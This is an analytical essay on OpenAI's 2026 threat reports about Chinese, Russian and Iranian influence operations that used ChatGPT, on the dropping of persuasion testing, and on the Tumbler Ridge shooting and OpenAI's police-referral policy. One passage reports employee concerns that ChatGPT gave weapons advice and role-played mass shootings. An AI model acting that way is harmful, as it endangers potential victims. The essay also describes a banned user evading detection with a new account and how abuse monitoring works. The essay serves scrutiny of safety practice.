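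The timing also mattered because politicians who wanted to dismiss local opponents of data centres could now point to a real Chinese campaign. In May the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, had said that hostility to data centres was not "organic" and might in some cases have links to foreign money, as The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices* recounts. But a few cartoons with almost no readers can't explain how widespread the opposition is. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* cited a Gallup poll in which more Americans said they would oppose a data centre near them than a nuclear power plant.

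Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, doubted that the campaign was serious. He told reporters that China's work with AI had been "interesting but not effective" and questioned why a government that really wanted to sway the debate would use OpenAI's products.

OpenAI's wording answers some of this criticism. The company wrote that the operators had tried to exploit existing concerns, and that it could not tell why they had chosen an American model. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT*, though mocking in tone, accepted that the company was not blaming China for public opposition. The evidence in the report seems sound as far as outsiders can follow it. The company's self-interest is more apparent in its decision to devote a whole report to campaigns that almost nobody noticed.

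### Building a false institution

The Russian operators who promoted the International Burke Institute put in far more effort. OpenAI found in August 2026 that the institute's website listed famous scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and had a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One article, on migration, was attributed to an Australian professor of food science.

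The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts that linked to the site. The articles and country reports came from other sources. One article referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light, which suggests that the text was machine-translated from a Slavic language.

OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three. Most posts got few views, but related Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. The institute disputed the French newspaper Le Monde's reporting on the case, but its statement was unsigned and did not address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner, according to CFR's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

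### "Dark Clark" and Category Five

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced two more cases in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. It named the Russian case "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, the invented head of a fake research centre in Latin America. Lautman (2026) notes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that the centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research.

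The high rating came from a different part of the operation. The operators said that in May 2026 they posed as the education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news story about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed to support Bandera from entering Poland. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching operation it had found because of that public response.

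OpenAI rated "Dark Clark" Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. This fits Nimmo's definition, since a prominent politician repeated the story. The operation arguably belongs in Category Six, because the schools took concrete action on a fake instruction. But the politician's suggestion was not a policy, and someone on the Polish far right was probably already inclined to attack Bandera's admirers. The rating is based on how far one story got, and the operation as a whole did not have that kind of audience.

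AI contributed little to the operation's effect. In most cases OpenAI did not see the operators create campaign material with its models. They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also generated some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and Antoniuk reports that at least some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. But neither NPR nor Lautman reports that ChatGPT wrote the email to the schools. Linvill thought the operators had used AI as a shortcut and that it helped get them caught.

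Those internal reports are hard to rely on as evidence. The operators took credit for a false story about President Javier Milei of Argentina buying Cartier collars for his dogs, and for graffiti against him in Buenos Aires. Investigators had previously linked both to Politology, a Russian network with roots in the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations. OpenAI could not determine whether the "Dark Clark" operators belonged to that network or were claiming other people's work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the company warned readers not to take the operators' claims of impact at face value. The Category Five rating is better supported than most of those claims because the news stories and the politician's response are public.

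### "Bogus Bylines"

The Iranian operation was less spectacular but relied more on AI. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 of the articles in roughly a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. NBC News reported that Middle East Monitor, a British site, had published at least 21 articles under four of the invented names.

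OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the operators' batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone answered, Category Two. Separate ratings make sense because a single one would have hidden the difference. But "mainstream media" does not fit some of the outlets well. One of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American progressive site. Anyone can sign up there and staff do not review posts before publication, so posting there is closer to using social media than to convincing an editor.

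Linvill thought AI had done more than save the Iranians time. It helped them write English natural enough for real outlets to publish, which he thought a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to do a few years earlier. So the operation with the lower rating benefited more from AI. OpenAI's conclusion that both cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" is true of their design, but it somewhat understates how much fluent English can help a writer who has to get past an editor.

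The company also concluded from its 30 cases that operations that place material in real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This is plausible, but audience figures would test it better than Breakout ratings, which partly build in the answer by putting operations that break into mainstream media in Category Four or above.

### How far to trust the reports

OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot see the prompts, account records or failed leads behind them. Outsiders can check public details, such as whether a post exists or who shared it, as VIGINUM did with Stop News. But they need OpenAI's data to check a claim that a set of accounts belonged to one group.

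The published cases are also a poor sample of propaganda made with AI. OpenAI's investigators can only catch people who use its products, and they probably catch the careless ones more often. OpenAI noted in June 2026 that the Chinese "cyber special operations" relied on Chinese models that operators run on their own machines. It cannot observe that work. If the most capable groups prefer such models, the low ratings could be accurate for every published case and still understate the overall threat.

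The number of networks also does not measure how common misuse is. Calculating a rate would require a denominator, such as the number of accounts investigators examined, and an estimate of the misuse they missed. The total can rise because there is more abuse, because OpenAI hired more investigators, or because Meta sent a useful tip.

Finally, OpenAI sells AI models, so it has an interest in the reports' usual finding that propagandists gain little from such models. This is a reason for caution but not disbelief, because OpenAI did publish a Category Five case, and Meta, which has different data, reported a similar finding in 2024. The reports are strongest as evidence that particular operations existed and used ChatGPT in particular ways, and much weaker as evidence of how much AI propaganda there is.

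### The end of persuasion testing

These limits matter more because OpenAI now relies on investigations for a risk it used to test for before release. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. In 2024, testers compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations with human attempts to change people's political opinions. The model was not more persuasive than the humans overall, but it beat them in three of twelve comparisons, and OpenAI rated its persuasion risk "medium".

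OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. It would instead handle the risk through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations into misuse, including influence operations. Under the new framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new and either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

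One reasonable argument for the change is that propaganda usually does its harm gradually, so a company can ban the operators and warn the public before the harm is complete. The threat reports also suggest that distribution is the harder problem. Investigators can find out whether a newspaper printed an article, which a test with paid volunteers reading it cannot predict.

Critics thought OpenAI was giving up too much. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that it was a mistake to downgrade the risk while language models were becoming more persuasive. Monitoring also starts only after release, whereas a pre-release test lets a company change or delay the model. The "Bogus Bylines" operation ran for more than a year before OpenAI announced its ban.

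Another problem with replacing the old tests is that they measured how much a model could shift opinions, while the Breakout Scale measures how far material spreads. A year of low ratings therefore cannot show that a new model is no more persuasive than the last one. An operator who used a chatbot to argue with voters one at a time in private messages might leave almost nothing public for investigators to rate.

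## When to report a dangerous user to the police

OpenAI's investigators sometimes find a user who seems to be planning violence. Closing the account cuts off the user's access to ChatGPT but doesn't warn anyone who may be in danger. So OpenAI also has to decide whether to report the user to the police on its own initiative, which is called a law-enforcement referral.

Answering a police request for data is separate from reporting a user, because the police are already interested in that user. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests.

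### From a flag to a referral

Software usually flags a case first. In October 2025 a member of the investigations team described a monitoring system that raises an alert when a user's messages seem to be getting more frightening, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026). Trained staff then read the messages in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the alert, ban the user for breaking the rules or pass the case on, though they pass on few cases. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the next stage as a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk using structured criteria and may notify the police.

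In 2025 OpenAI's threshold for referring a user to the police was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that a company spokeswoman gave the Wall Street Journal that wording. "Credible" rules out most fiction and angry talk, and "imminent" rules out someone who might act one day. The threshold also excludes people who may harm only themselves, whom OpenAI decided not to report because of the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". The privacy company Osano discussed that decision in its newsletter.

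An invented example shows why the threshold is hard to set. Suppose ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users and 1 in 10 million of them is planning violence, which makes 120 people. A filter catches all 120 but also wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the other users, producing about 120,000 false alarms, or a thousand for every real case. If human reviewers then cleared 99% of the innocent users and kept all 120 planners, the list would still include about 1,200 innocent people. Requiring a named target or a date would shorten the list further, but it would also remove every planner who mentioned neither.

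Real messages can be just as ambiguous. Futurism reported that Phoenix Ikner, the accused gunman in a 2025 shooting that killed two people at Florida State University, had asked ChatGPT how the country would react to a shooting, how to turn off his weapon's safety switch and what ammunition to use. A journalism student might ask the first question, and a new hunter might ask the other two. The questions look much worse together, so a reviewer needs to see all three.

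### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a Canadian teenager who had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the usage policies and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account and did not contact the police.

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, confirmed this sequence of events in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, on 26 February 2026. She wrote that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning" from what it could see at the time.

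The known details of the internal debate come from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that about a dozen employees discussed the messages. According to the Journal, some of them saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to alert the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it.

Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed her. O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

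On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to the authorities, she killed five students and a teacher before killing herself, and had already killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. About two dozen other people were injured.

The attack came eight months after the flag. Few people would call a danger that far off imminent, so OpenAI may have applied its threshold correctly and still have made a terrible mistake. A ban alone was also a weak response, because it cut off the account OpenAI was watching, and the police never learned what the reviewers had read. Nobody can know whether a call in June would have prevented the shooting, since the police might have found no crime to act on.

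### Who made the decision

In April 2026 the families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Mother Jones (2026), they allege that OpenAI knew Van Rootselaar was planning the attack and chose not to warn the authorities "after a contentious internal debate". They also allege that she used ChatGPT to plan it.

According to one of these lawsuits, OpenAI's systems flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". The phrase could be the name of a category in the software, in which case it would not prove that a human reviewer had found a plan.

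People who were at the school during the attack, including students, teachers and the principal, filed 30 more complaints on 2 September that go further than the earlier ones. According to Bond, the plaintiffs allege that Intelligence and Investigations judged the chats to be "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They claim that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone below him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. The complaint makes this allegation "on information and belief", which means that the plaintiff believes it to be true but has no direct knowledge of it.

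The investigators report to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. He called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision and denied that political or public relations concerns played any part. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon did not say who made the decision or whether the investigators had recommended a referral.

The Journal reported that some employees wanted to call the police, which supports part of the plaintiffs' account. But a few employees arguing for a call is weaker than a formal recommendation from the whole team, and The Decoder's summary of the article doesn't describe any involvement by Lehane. So far, the plaintiffs are the only source for the claim that public relations staff overruled the investigators. OpenAI's internal messages could show whether it is true, if they become public in court.

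Altman has apologised to the people of Tumbler Ridge for the company's failure to alert the police.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced changes in O'Leary's letter, in its April post and in an October post called "Community safety report and new protections for teens". It also extended its alerts to parents in July.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases; a user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack |
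| 26 February | Promises of a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the automated thresholds |
| 28 April | Better recognition of warning signs that build up over long conversations; a planned feature to notify an adult user's chosen contact |
| July | Alerts to parents with linked accounts when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence |
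| 30 October | Less detail about past mass attacks for everyone; less practical information about weapons for teenagers; automatic ending of chats fixated on violence, with possible account pauses |
| 30 October | A promise to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027 |

The more flexible criteria matter most for referrals. The wording of the threshold has barely changed, and in April OpenAI still promised to notify the police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Yet O'Leary wrote that under the new protocol the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025. If almost the same words can lead to opposite decisions about the same chats, users can learn very little from the published threshold about when OpenAI will report them.

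In her letter, written 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary dated the work with outside experts on the criteria to "several months" earlier, so the new approach was probably under way before the attack. She did not mention any review of accounts OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. Rereading the most serious of those cases could have given the company a second chance to report Van Rootselaar.

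The October measures are meant to intervene earlier, and they affect many people who pose no danger. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits on past attacks apply whatever the user's reason for asking and cover details available elsewhere online, so a historian studying how an attacker obtained guns will get less help. Teenagers face limits on practical information about weapons even when a question looks harmless, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

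Ending a chat automatically stops the model from reinforcing a fixation, but it also ends any chance of calming the person down in that conversation, which OpenAI had promised in February to work on. The company has not published evidence on which effect is larger.

### How many users OpenAI reports

Some OpenAI employees have objected that the company reports too few users to the police. *OpenAI employees have raised alarms internally over failures to alert law enforcement*, a May 2026 Wall Street Journal article by Georgia Wells, describes their concerns about users who told ChatGPT about plans for real violence. It also reports that the chatbot gave advice on weapons and role-played mass shootings.

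In the October post, OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. It gave no number for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell whether the more flexible criteria have led to more referrals. It also didn't disclose how many users or conversations the referrals came from, which outsiders would need to calculate a rate.

The number of referrals can't show whether OpenAI is reporting the right people. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not disclose which countries received the referrals or how many led to arrests or charges. OpenAI has promised "relevant data" in the first safety report, which will cover the second half of 2026, but has not committed to publishing any of these details.

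To support its claim that referrals were disrupting violent plots, OpenAI linked to two news stories. One was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, probably describes the same case. According to the entry, a man repeatedly typed detailed plans to kill his ex-girlfriend, OpenAI told the FBI, and the police arrested him. This case would probably have met even the 2025 threshold, because it had an identifiable victim and a detailed plan.

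The other story was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accuse him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He was therefore arrested in June, so this referral can't be among the 200 from the third quarter.

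His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's side of the conversation. If so, that is a serious gap, because the meaning of a violent message can depend on whether the user brought up the idea unprompted or the model had been playing along with a story. The case may still have protected a child, but it also shows how much a referral can harm a suspect before a court decides whether he meant what he typed.

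### Why child abuse material is different

OpenAI has much less discretion over child abuse material. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual exploitation on their services to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearing house that reviews the reports and sends them to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, about 300 for every violence referral after adjusting for the different lengths of the two reporting periods.

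That ratio doesn't compare numbers of offenders, because OpenAI may submit several reports about the same user or image and counts follow-up reports too. The total also depends on how hard the company looks. *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* says that spokesperson Gaby Raila attributed part of an earlier rise to investment in reviewing capacity and to new products that let users upload images.

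The legal duty works fairly well here because the material is usually illegal. Software can recognise known images, and a reviewer doesn't have to predict what the user will do next, as they would with a threat of violence. A novelist, a frightened pupil and a future attacker could all write identical descriptions of a school shooting.

### Should the law require companies to report threats?

Supporters of a legal duty object to leaving the decision with the company. Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, now co-directs Maiden Labs, a non-profit that studies AI risks. He told Bond that Tumbler Ridge exposed the dangers of self-regulation, because only the companies that profit from AI examine the safety systems. In Congress, Foushee and Thompson wrote a letter that criticised the decision not to report Van Rootselaar and urged immediate action on the risks of chatbots.

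Marple's argument about incentives is strong. A company that reports a harmless user may face an angry customer and bad press, but if it stays silent, usually nobody finds out unless someone dies. OpenAI also rewrote its criteria for reporting users, and no outside body approved either version. A law could set the same minimum standard for every AI company, so that a dangerous user could not avoid it by switching chatbots.

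Medicine has a precedent in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom their patient seriously threatens. But unlike a therapist, who knows the patient and can ask more questions, OpenAI's reviewers work from a transcript and may not know the user's real name.

Privacy is the main objection to a similar duty for chatbots. People tell ChatGPT things they would not tell a friend, and someone troubled by violent thoughts may stop asking for help if a stranger could read the chat and call the police. Osano asked what criteria the reviewers use, how OpenAI trains them and what legal basis it has for sharing the conversations. OpenAI's April post answered some of this by describing training, limited access to user data and confidentiality rules, but it did not include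 the structured criteria.

A duty with penalties would also push companies to report too much. If a company can be fined for missing an attacker but faces no penalty for reporting an innocent person, it is safest sending every doubtful case to the police. In the invented example, the company would report at least 1,200 innocent people, and far more if reviewers became nervous. Police would have to assess these reports with less information about ChatGPT than OpenAI has, and some armed officers would go to the homes of people who were only writing fiction.

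Copying the child abuse law for threats could also give companies a reason to monitor less, because that law requires them to report what they find but not to search for it. Requiring companies to search would remove that incentive, but the government would then be ordering surveillance of private conversations.

A narrower law could let companies decide which users to refer to the police and give an independent body the power to inspect those decisions. Its staff could check a sample of cases against the company's own criteria, including cases where the company banned a user and told nobody. This would address Marple's complaint about who looks at the safety systems without sending the police every alarming chat. The inspectors would still have to read some very private conversations, and they could find a bad decision only after the company had made it.
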